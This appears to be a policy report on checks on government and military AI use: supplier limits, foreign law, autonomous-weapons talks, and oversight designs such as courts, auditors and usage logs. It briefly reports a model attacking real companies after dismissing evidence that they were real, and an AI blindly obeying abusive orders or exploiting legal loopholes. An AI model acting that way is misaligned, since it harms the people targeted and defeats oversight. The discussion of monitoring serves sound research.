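Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent. The surviving order is narrower. It bars contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance of" a Pentagon contract, but the National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude. To be safe, some contractors may remove all of Anthropic's products, even where the order doesn't require it.

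The ruling also threatens the tools that suppliers use to enforce limits. A trained refusal, a filter that blocks prompts and a cloud company's ability to cut off service could all count as ways to "deny" a function. The law firm writing in the National Law Review extrapolates that even a software company that can suspend a customer for not paying might qualify, though the defense secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security. OpenAI is more exposed than an ordinary software company because the Pentagon might dislike how OpenAI uses its control over its safety software.

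Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. Every company that trains its own model is able to do so, so a company can look safer only by appearing less willing. This favors vague terms like Google's. A supplier that wants a firm limit now has a reason to get the Pentagon to agree to it before signing, and to avoid reopening the subject later.

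The threat of exclusion will worry some companies more than others. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. This suggests that a very large company can survive being excluded, but a small firm that sells mainly to the military might not. The Pentagon also needs good models, and it would have fewer to choose from if it designated every supplier that disagreed with it.

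Under FASCSA, an exclusion can spread to civilian agencies after a review by several departments, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). A company that rejected a clause about weapons could then also lose health and tax agencies as customers.

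## How other governments divide the task

No American law clearly requires an intelligence agency to seek a judge's approval before buying records of a million people's movements. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, would normally need a judge's approval to keep the same records. Weak rules on military AI are more widespread than this gap in surveillance law, because Britain, China and European Union members rely mostly on policies that their own governments write and can change.

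### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and covers AI ranging from exam-marking software to frontier models. But Article 2 excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. One reason is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state.

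The exclusion depends on the purpose of the system, regardless of who owns it. If an army lends the police a system that finds vehicles in drone video, the Act applies to what the police do with it. The maker of a general-purpose model keeps its duties under the Act because it sells the same model to banks and schools. Those duties mostly concern testing and documentation, and do not let the EU control how a defence ministry uses the model.

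The Act's limits on biometric identification still bind the police. Article 5 allows them to scan faces live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. National law must also permit it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. Article 5 also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, and most systems that infer religion or political views from biometric data.

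These bans would do little about the profiles of a million people described earlier. Inferring someone's religion from their face is biometric categorization, but inferring it from phone location data that shows weekly visits to a mosque is not. EU data protection law might restrict police use of location data for this purpose, but that law also excludes national security.

In Europe, national governments, parliaments and courts regulate intelligence agencies, with some help from European judges. In 2020 the EU's highest court held that EU law applies when a government orders phone companies to store or hand over data, even for national security. The ruling may not cover data that a government buys, because a purchase involves no such order. *Chatrie*, the US Supreme Court's decision on phone locations, has the same possible gap. Germany's constitutional court went further that year, ruling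 that the country's foreign intelligence agency must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad. Germany then created an independent council, which includes judges, to review the agency's surveillance.

The EU has set one limit on weapons through its budget. The law behind the European Defence Fund, which has roughly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, bars grants for developing lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people. The ban resembles the spending conditions the US Congress can impose. It applies only to the fund's money, so a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

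### Britain's warrants for bulk data

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 regulates bulk personal datasets, which no general American statute singles out. These datasets contain information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services and are unlikely to become so. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant to keep or examine one, even if they bought it from a broker. Under what officials call the "double lock", a minister has to decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, has to approve the decision.

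The commissioner reviews the minister's reasons instead of deciding from scratch, so a carefully written application will usually succeed. But GCHQ would still have to explain to someone outside the agency why it needed a million people's movements, and the warrant would list the purposes for which staff could examine them. The Act does not specify how this applies to a language model that reads every record and shows an analyst only 50 names.

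Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner also checks what happens afterward, with inspectors who visit the agencies and a panel of technical experts who advise on new technology. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without first proving that it happened. In the United States, the lawyers and journalists who challenged Section 702 lost because they lacked such proof.

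These checks had mixed results in a case involving MI5. In 2023 the tribunal found that MI5 had held people's data unlawfully between 2014 and 2019 because it had not followed the rules for storing and deleting it. The double lock had not prevented this because the people approving warrants relied on MI5's assurances about how it handled data. MI5 did not report the problem to the commissioner until 2019, years after some of its staff knew about it.

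In 2024, the UK Parliament loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. An intelligence agency can now approve such a dataset internally if it belongs to a category that a commissioner has already authorized. The government wanted the change partly so that agencies could train AI on this data. Phone location histories should not qualify, because the test is how private the information is, whereas the American category of "publicly available information" can include anything for sale.

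The dataset rules cover only the three intelligence agencies. If the Ministry of Defence's own intelligence staff bought the file, they would have to follow data protection and human rights law but would not need a warrant under this part of the Act.

### Britain's rules for military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook for AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive published in November 2024. It turns five ethical principles from 2022 into instructions for project teams, who must assess a system's risks before and during its use. Each major defence organization must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, these rules are internal policy, so a minister can change them without asking Parliament.

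The 2022 policy of Britain's defence ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Ministers have also said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked for a working definition of such weapons, but the government declined to adopt one. Without one, it is hard for Parliament to tell whether a new weapon contradicts the ministers' statement.

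### China's duties to assist

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Other laws require network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Rostoum concludes in an essay for CEPA that Chinese companies therefore cannot legally resist defense work or set conditions on it.

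That is probably right for intelligence but slightly too broad for weapons. The intelligence law does not order companies to build targeting systems, and a company that disliked military work might quietly avoid bidding for it. It is much harder to imagine a Chinese company refusing in public and then suing the government, as Anthropic did.

China publishes some limits. Its 2021 privacy law permits face recognition in public places only when it is necessary for public security, and requires state bodies to stay within their legal powers. In practice this restricts a shop much more than the police, whose work is public security. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a model the army uses internally.

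China's published position on weapons is also narrow. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The features it listed for these weapons include killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop once started. An autonomous drone with a working off switch would not fit that description. President Xi Jinping did agree with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

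The Chinese government has ample authority over its suppliers and can get access to their systems if it wants, so companies are largely unable to restrict the state. No independent court or legislature can make the security agencies obey the published limits either, and outsiders know little about any internal rules.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have no domestic frontier AI company with which to dispute limits on use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills on general-purpose AI, and found 101 that qualified by July 30, 2026. They used the original texts to record every provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing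 models, prohibiting uses and reporting serious incidents, and noted where a full search had found nothing.

The study deliberately excludes defense and national security, so it has no finding on military limits. Its stated reasons are that exemptions like the EU's recur across the sample and that many of the rules are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. Any comparison of countries' military AI rules has the same problem, because it can cover only what governments choose to publish.

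Only 12 of the 127 prohibitions the study found concerned civilian surveillance, and eight of those came from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. This understates the protection people have, because the study counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks. Britain's law on bulk datasets would be excluded, although it may restrict an agency's use of AI more than many of the rules the study included.

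The results on enforcement are more worrying. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and 56 percent of the prohibitions mentioned no way of detecting a breach. Just 14 percent of the rest, or about eight of the 127 prohibitions, named a monitor other than the regulated party. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that tests AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes.

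Some governments use their purchasing power to compensate for weak laws. Japan's guideline on buying generative AI requires officials to check a system before using it and again after a major model update. The guideline is not a statute, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A defense ministry could adopt the same update rule, which would address one of the main weaknesses in the Pentagon's two-year timetable for assessing models.

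### Buying a foreign model

A government that buys an American model may have to follow both the supplier's rules and the US government's. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US export controls of June 2026 affected other countries. Anthropic needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to foreigners. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

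The restrictions that a foreign government inherits may also fail to protect its own people. If Britain's defence ministry copied the surveillance terms that Anthropic proposed or OpenAI signed, the ban would protect Americans in London but not other Londoners. A foreign government can ask for better terms, but a small one has little bargaining power when a few companies make all the best models.

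Suppliers may find it easier to enforce limits against a foreign government than against their own. Microsoft, for example, enforced limits against an Israeli intelligence unit. This can help protect people under surveillance, but it also lets a foreign company overrule a buyer's elected government.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. A ministry can run an open-weight model on its own computers and set its own limits, and neither the supplier nor Washington can switch it off. But open-weight models perform worse. In a British and American test of hacking ability, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Many American allies would also hesitate to rely on a Chinese model for defense.

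### The weapons talks in Geneva

International rules could in principle fill some of the gaps between national ones. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on the "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements describe the weapons, require human judgment and control, and restrict systems that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design,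 development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Concern about reliability was Amodei's main reason for keeping Claude out of such weapons.

Governments already disagree about what the elements mean. According to the transcript of preparations in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States praised the text but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. Turkey said that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standards, according to another United Nations transcript.

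Most countries want binding rules on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Britain has been more cautious than some of its allies and did not join the 42 states that declared an earlier draft of the elements ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

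The treaty's review conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process that does not need everyone's consent, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Countries used that route to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting treaty.

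### What a weapons agreement would bind

A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, and would take effect six months after the twentieth state accepted it. If the parties adopted one at the end of 2028, it would be very unlikely to apply to any state before the second half of 2029.

An agreement from the GGE on LAWS talks would also leave out most of what the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about. The talks do not deal with surveillance. The group's draft *Rolling text* (2025), which the September elements have replaced, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Software that proposes 1,000 targets a day for an officer to approve would probably fall outside such a definition.

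A working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. This ban would be easier to apply than a standard of appropriate judgment because it depends on what the weapon attacks rather than how carefully someone supervised it. It would also prohibit the drone army that Amodei fears, if the governments most able to build one agreed to the ban.

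Governments sometimes resist international limits even on uses they say they would never adopt. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a non-binding resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

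Checking compliance would be difficult even with a binding treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. They have no comparable test for AI. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and an army might remove the approval requirement with a software update after the inspectors leave.

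## Institutional designs that could close the gap

Someone who can read a drone's software and logs can often learn what a treaty inspector cannot see from the outside. Most proposals for limiting government uses of AI would give that kind of access to someone outside the office that uses the system. The proposals differ in whether this person learns of a use before or after it happens, and in whether this person can stop it.

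### Approval by Congress before deployment

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes the most demanding check, in which Congress would list the government functions where AI is most open to abuse and ban AI from those functions by default. These could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops inside the country.

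To use AI in one of these functions, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the model, its safeguards and its test results. The proposal would also cover who may operate the system, for what purposes, and which later changes are allowed. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting that one deployment. Officials who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

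Agencies could still develop and test systems without asking permission. Congress would also exempt narrow AI, which does one limited task and is unlikely to replace many civil servants.

O'Keefe's argument resembles Amodei's about drone armies, but it also covers civil servants. Soldiers and officials have their own duty to the law and can be prosecuted, which gives them reason to refuse an abusive order. The threat of prosecution would not deter an obedient AI system, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate already votes on who runs a department, so O'Keefe thinks Congress should have a similar say over a system that does the department's work. Congress also cannot foresee every design choice well enough to write rules for it, but it can judge a particular system from its test results.

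An obvious objection is that gridlock might stretch the approval of a single system to a year, since in 2026 the Senate could not agree to start debating the annual defense bill. O'Keefe accepts that this concern is reasonable but replies that early Congresses decided details such as the number of troops and their daily rations. He also wants Congress to have its own technical office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and secure computers for examining classified systems.

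O'Keefe's proposed default ban would not end the gridlock in Congress, but it would shift the burden of it to agencies. At present, if Congress does nothing, an agency can go ahead with a use that no law forbids. Under the proposal, the agency would have to wait for Congress to authorize the use. Waiting makes sense for a system that selects people to prosecute, but less sense for one that translates intercepted threats.

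An agency could also evade the ban by calling a deployment a test. The penalties might not deter this. O'Keefe models them partly on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not provided, and nobody appears ever to have been convicted under it.

### A review board with security clearances

An oversight board could examine many more systems than Congress can. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* recommends the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model, because it has brought independent experts into some of the government's most sensitive programs. An AI board would need the same access to classified files, engineers who could run their own tests, and authority over military as well as counterterrorism work.

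The existing board's best-known success as an adviser began in January 2014, when it reported that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no adequate legal basis. The board also said it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk program the following year. But the program had been running for more than a decade, and the board reported on it only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked the program's existence.

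The board's main weakness is that it can do very little without a quorum, which it lost when Trump removed three members in 2025. Congress could let the remaining members keep working and publishing without one. It could also try to protect members from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has become skeptical of such protections and in 2020 struck down one for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

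### A specialised court

Congress could require agencies to apply to a court before using an AI model to analyze records of more than, say, 1,000 people in the United States. It could extend the authority of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has ruled on secret applications since 1979, or create a similar court for AI. The surveillance court's 11 members are federal judges chosen by the chief justice, and the president cannot dismiss them.

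The surveillance court's judges were less passive than its denial rate suggests. The court denied only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, which is why critics call it a rubber stamp. But its staff often send drafts back, and in a three-month count in 2013, the court found that about a quarter of applications had changed substantially before a judge ruled.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's handling of the phone records program is harder to defend. In 2006, after hearing only from the government's lawyers, the court secretly accepted that a law on records "relevant" to an investigation let the government collect phone records in bulk. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court that heard from both sides held that the law did not allow this. Congress has since created a panel of outside lawyers who can argue the other side in important surveillance cases.

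The court has also ruled against the government, finding in 2011 that part of the National Security Agency's collection under Section 702 was unconstitutional because the agency was picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The judges depended on the government for this information, which it gave them about three years after they first approved the program. Britain's judicial commissioners had the same problem with MI5's assurances about its data. A court for AI would therefore need its own engineers and direct access to usage logs to check that systems work as described.

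### Classified notice to Congress

Under a 1991 law, the president must approve each covert action in writing and report it to the congressional intelligence committees, normally before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight leading members of Congress. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive military and cyber operations. Congress could require similar notice when an agency first uses a frontier model to choose targets or to analyze Americans' data in bulk.

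Notice takes very little time and keeps the secret among people who already handle classified information. But members who object cannot stop the operation, and can only complain privately or try to cut its funding later. They also may not understand what they are told. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not properly assess a secret surveillance program, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult his staff.

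*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies a similar problem in the Pentagon's most secret weapons programs. The defense secretary can "waive" normal reporting for some of them, so that only the leaders of the relevant committees and a few staff hear the details. Patell and Guest suggest barring such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They aim to reassure foreign rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but the change would also help domestic oversight.

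### Standard terms written in public

Each of the Pentagon's suppliers has negotiated its own terms, mostly in secret. A standard clause, published in draft for public comment, would give them all the same terms. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* adds that while a weapons review establishes whether the military may lawfully use a system, purchasing terms can influence how engineers design it.

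The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, wrote such a clause in 2026. Its March draft gave the government a license to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred models from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's own policies, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Industry objected strongly, and GSA dropped both provisions in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft instead limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract.

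FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and changed the text again. The clause took effect on October 19 as an interim policy, with formal rulemaking to follow. Models must give the government commercially reasonable means of human oversight, intervention and tracing. A model that works through intermediate steps must provide, in an audit trail, a summary of the steps it records, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

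Within about three months, public comment led the government to remove a civilian version of the standard that the Pentagon and Anthropic had fought over. But the critics who influenced the change were mostly companies protecting their products, and the clause protects them and the government better than it protects the public. A supplier must report a serious violation within 72 hours of learning about it, while nothing comparable seems to require an agency to tell the supplier when the agency's staff have misused a model.

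The Pentagon could copy the process, but it would have to make sure that the clause reached its AI deals, many of which are reportedly "other transaction" agreements that fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the safeguards in these agreements are whatever the two sides negotiate. The government would also need enough contracting officers to enforce the terms, and *Governance as a “Blocker”* warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking that workforce.

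### Arbitrators who can read classified files

A supplier that suspects a breach has poor options. Tillipman explains that in an ordinary federal contract the supplier must usually keep working and seek money afterward, while an other transaction agreement contains a dispute procedure only if the parties wrote one. Ending the contract is also risky. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* asks whether OpenAI would dare to terminate if it had even a 20% chance of losing in court and paying heavy damages.

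The two sides could instead agree in advance on a neutral arbitrator with a security clearance, such as a retired judge. If a supplier's cleared engineer saw something suspicious, the arbitrator could read the relevant logs and the government's legal memo and decide within days whether the contract allowed the use, while the rest of the service kept running. Large construction projects already have standing dispute boards, whose members follow the work and settle disputes while building continues. Federal law lets agencies agree to binding arbitration once they have issued guidance, in consultation with the attorney general, on when to use it.

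The Pentagon would probably object to an outsider ruling on a military operation. The contract could let a commander continue despite an adverse ruling, provided the Pentagon reported this to the defense committees. That would weaken the ruling, but it would still give the supplier a safe way to raise a concern and Congress a reason to ask questions.

Arbitration cannot fix a badly written limit. An arbitrator applying OpenAI's surveillance ban would still have to decide what "consistent with applicable laws" means. Arbitrators also hear only the disputes that someone brings.

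### Auditors with access to usage logs

Alex Turner, the researcher who criticized Google's Pentagon contract, tried to persuade the company to adopt a detailed alternative before it signed. His proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, would bar the company's AI from helping to select and attack targets unless a person made an independent judgment about each attack. It would also bar the AI from using bulk data, including purchased data, to profile people whom no specific facts connect to wrongdoing or an armed conflict.

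Turner proposes basing the permitted uses on what the company can monitor. AI for targeting or intelligence on individuals would run only where the company could monitor it and suspend it within 72 hours. On disconnected networks, the company would supply only models for single tasks such as translation, after trying to remove their ability to profile people or choose targets. The licenses for these models would expire after 12 months.

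A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. A seven-member company body, mostly AI researchers, would review sensitive contracts within 10 business days, or 20 if necessary. Two or three members would have top-secret clearances and give the others unclassified summaries. The body could not block a contract, but an annual report to the company's AI staff would state how often executives had overruled it.

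*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares AI oversight to bank supervision, which works because no individual bank chooses or pays its supervisor, and because the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order. By that standard, Turner's review body is only an adviser and would not be enough. The paper proposes putting supervisors inside AI companies, paying them from a pooled fund, and letting them halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability.

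Giving an outsider the power to halt a military system would conflict with NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. Turner's 72-hour suspension would conflict with it too. An auditor who could read the logs and report to the inspector general and Congress, but could not switch anything off, would fit the memorandum much better.

The state-owned software that Wei and Shu propose would keep the logs for every supplier's model in one place. But an agency that controlled the logs could also delete them, so the auditor would need a copy that the agency's staff could not alter.

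Turner sent his framework to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Hassabis passed it to policy staff. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the senior staff never replied and that Google signed its contract a few weeks later. Google had little reason to accept limits that its competitors could refuse, which is an argument for putting audits in a standard contract clause.

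### A public specification and a register of decisions

A model specification describes how a developer intends a model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest that the US government publish one for its own models and change it only through a public process. If an official removed one of the specification's guarantees, auditors would monitor what happened, and as few people as possible would have access to the altered model. An outsider could see, for example, that the government had deleted a rule against profiling Americans on a certain date.

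The text would be useful for showing what officials intended, but it wouldn't guarantee how a model behaves. Patell and Guest acknowledge that developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and that someone who has a copy of the model can cheaply undo its training. A secret model might also have a secret specification, but Congress could at least require agencies to disclose that an unpublished exception exists.

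Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of consequential decisions. Before acting on a decision, an organization would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would add the outcome later. For governments, the register would cover every program that deploys frontier AI, and secrecy would apply to a record's content, "never to the existence of the record".

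A public entry for a Pentagon program might state only that the program analyzes data on people in the United States, that a named official approved it on March 3, and that someone had objected. A member of Congress would then know what to ask for. An intelligence agency could fairly reply that even this would alert a target in some cases. Delaying publication by six months, or publishing only totals, would reduce that risk.

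Each AI agent would also have an entry in the register, with a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. Otherwise an agent may keep running after the person who set it up has changed jobs. The register's main weakness is that a record has no effect if nobody acts on it. Staff might also record objections only after the decision, when it is too late to change it.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

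O'Keefe (2025) argues that AI agents in government should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when their users tell them to. Herbosch, Latsonas and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, say this duty includes refusing to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. The idea copies a soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders. An article in Lawfare points out that troops would have to refuse a president's order to assassinate a political rival, whereas an AI trained only to be loyal might obey.

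The proposal appears compatible with the Pentagon's position, since a model that refuses only unlawful orders still permits "all lawful uses". It is also the only design here that works at the model's speed and on a disconnected network. But someone has to decide which interpretation of the law the model is trained to follow. If the supplier decides, the Pentagon will object as it did to Anthropic, but if the administration's lawyers decide, the model will follow any order they have approved.

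A model would also have to recognize an unlawful order from limited information. Claude attacked real companies in 2026 after dismissing evidence that they were real, so a model could plausibly dismiss evidence that an order was unlawful.

The gaps in the law are a bigger problem. For example, *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* suggests that it would not be clearly illegal to place autonomous drones in every country with orders to attack that country's leader under certain conditions. O'Keefe later accepted that a law-following model could exploit loopholes, which is one reason he wants Congress to approve whole systems.

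### How the designs handle two hard cases

An agency that profiles a million people from purchased data needs different checks from a military command that approves 1,000 machine-proposed targets a day. The agency can usually wait for permission, but a target may move before the command receives it.

| Design | A million profiles | A thousand targets a day | When it acts | Cost to speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
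| Approval by Congress | Forbids them until a law allows the system | Applies only if Congress adds foreign targeting to its list | Before deployment | Months for each system |
| Review board | Can find the program and advise against it | Can criticize the process | Usually months later | Very little |
| Special court | Can refuse, if the agency applies | Unsuitable for individual targets | Before a large search | Days, except in emergencies |
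| Notice to Congress | Informs a few members | Informs a few members | Before use or within 48 hours | Very little |
| Arbitrator | Can rule on a reported breach | Can rule on a reported breach | Days after a complaint | A pause in the disputed use |
| Auditor with logs | Can detect the number of people | Can detect too little time per target | During use or soon after | Minutes, if a hold is automatic |
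| Register | Shows who approved the program | Shows who approved the process | Before use | Some paperwork |
| Law-following model | Probably allows them | Probably allows most of them | During use | None, unless it refuses by mistake |

The profiles show why timing matters. Suppose the model receives 200 people's records in each prompt and takes 10 seconds to answer. It would process a million people's records in 5,000 prompts, or about 14 hours. A 72-hour suspension or a monthly audit would come too late. If the logging software automatically paused any job that reached 1,000 people in the United States, it would stop this one at the fifth prompt, less than a minute after it began. A second official could then let the job resume in 15 minutes if a court or Congress had approved it.

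The pause works only if the software counts people across prompts, users and suppliers. Otherwise, an analyst could divide the million people among several models. The pause also needs a rule to enforce, because no law clearly requires permission for this search. Congress or a court could set that rule, and the logs would make the rule much harder to ignore.

Judges are the wrong choice for approving targets. At one hour per case, 1,000 targets would take a judge 1,000 hours, and judges have no training in weighing military advantage against civilian lives. In 2013 several senators suggested a court to approve drone strikes on American citizens abroad, but Congress never created one. Notice within 48 hours would be quick, but it would still arrive after officers had approved about 2,000 targets.

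Turner's first rule fits this case best, because a system fails it if targets arrive too quickly for genuine evaluation, even when a person approves each one. He leaves reviewers to judge what is too quick. A fixed minimum review time would be cruder but easier to audit. With a minimum of 10 minutes per target, 21 officers working eight-hour shifts could still review 1,000 targets a day. An auditor could check the times in the logs, count how often officers rejected a target, and test whether officers caught errors planted in exercises.

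If outdated data caused the strike on the girls' school in Minab, none of the designs would reliably have prevented it, though an auditor might have noticed that nobody was checking how old the records were.

### Delay and leaks

Most of the delay would come before a system is in use, when delay does less harm. Turner's standard ten-day review would fit within the 30 days that Hegseth allows for deploying a new model. Approval by Congress would take longer than that, so it suits only a short list of uses. Automated defenses need an exception, and Turner exempts systems that shoot down incoming missiles or drones.

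In an emergency, surveillance law already lets the attorney general authorize surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. An AI rule could work the same way, with officials deleting the results if the judge denied the application. Deletion is a useful remedy for profiles, but it can't undo an air strike, so the safeguards on targeting have to be in place before a campaign starts.

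The risk of leaks comes mainly from people with routine access, rather than from overseers. Three of the largest recent leaks came from a soldier (Chelsea Manning), a contractor (Edward Snowden) and an air guardsman (Jack Teixeira), all of whom had such access. The surveillance court has handled secrets for more than 45 years. However, a complete log of what every analyst asked a model would be very valuable to a foreign spy, so auditors should read it on government premises and the agency should delete older entries on a fixed schedule. Better ways to report misuse internally might also reduce leaks. MeriTalk reported that a pending Senate bill would create confidential and anonymous channels for this.

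### Capture and rubber stamps

An overseer can gradually adopt the views of the people it oversees. Rosenbacke and colleagues' practical test is to ask who can fire the overseer and who pays the overseer's pension. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books while earning millions from the company, and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose maker did some of the regulator's checking before two crashes killed 346 people. An auditor paid only by the Pentagon or only by a supplier would fail that test.

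Having formal power does not guarantee that a regulator will use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but did not use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving institutions a binding veto over transferring AI research to military use, and giving affected communities seats with equal power. It supports this with a simple model in which responsibility weakens as more people share it. If there are *n* people in the chain and each coordinates with the next with probability α, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, or about 13% for six people and α = 0.95. The model sets the share at 100% when there is a veto.

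The formula describes how a committee can leave nobody responsible. But it assumes its result for the veto, and real vetoes often go unused. The surveillance court can refuse any application, yet critics still call it a rubber stamp. Counting refusals is a poor way to test that criticism, since an agency may learn not to submit bad requests. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. An agency could publish that count without revealing any operation.

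### Binding a commander in chief

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to fund the military and make rules for it. Before *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Congress had allowed the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The president's orders also covered ships coming from French ports, and the Supreme Court held a captain liable for damages for seizing a ship under those broader orders. Congress can therefore limit how the military conducts a conflict, even one that Congress has authorized.

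A ban on a kind of weapon, a logging requirement or a condition on spending would probably be constitutional. A law requiring commanders to get consent from a judge or committee for each strike would be much more doubtful, because it would move battlefield decisions out of the chain of command.

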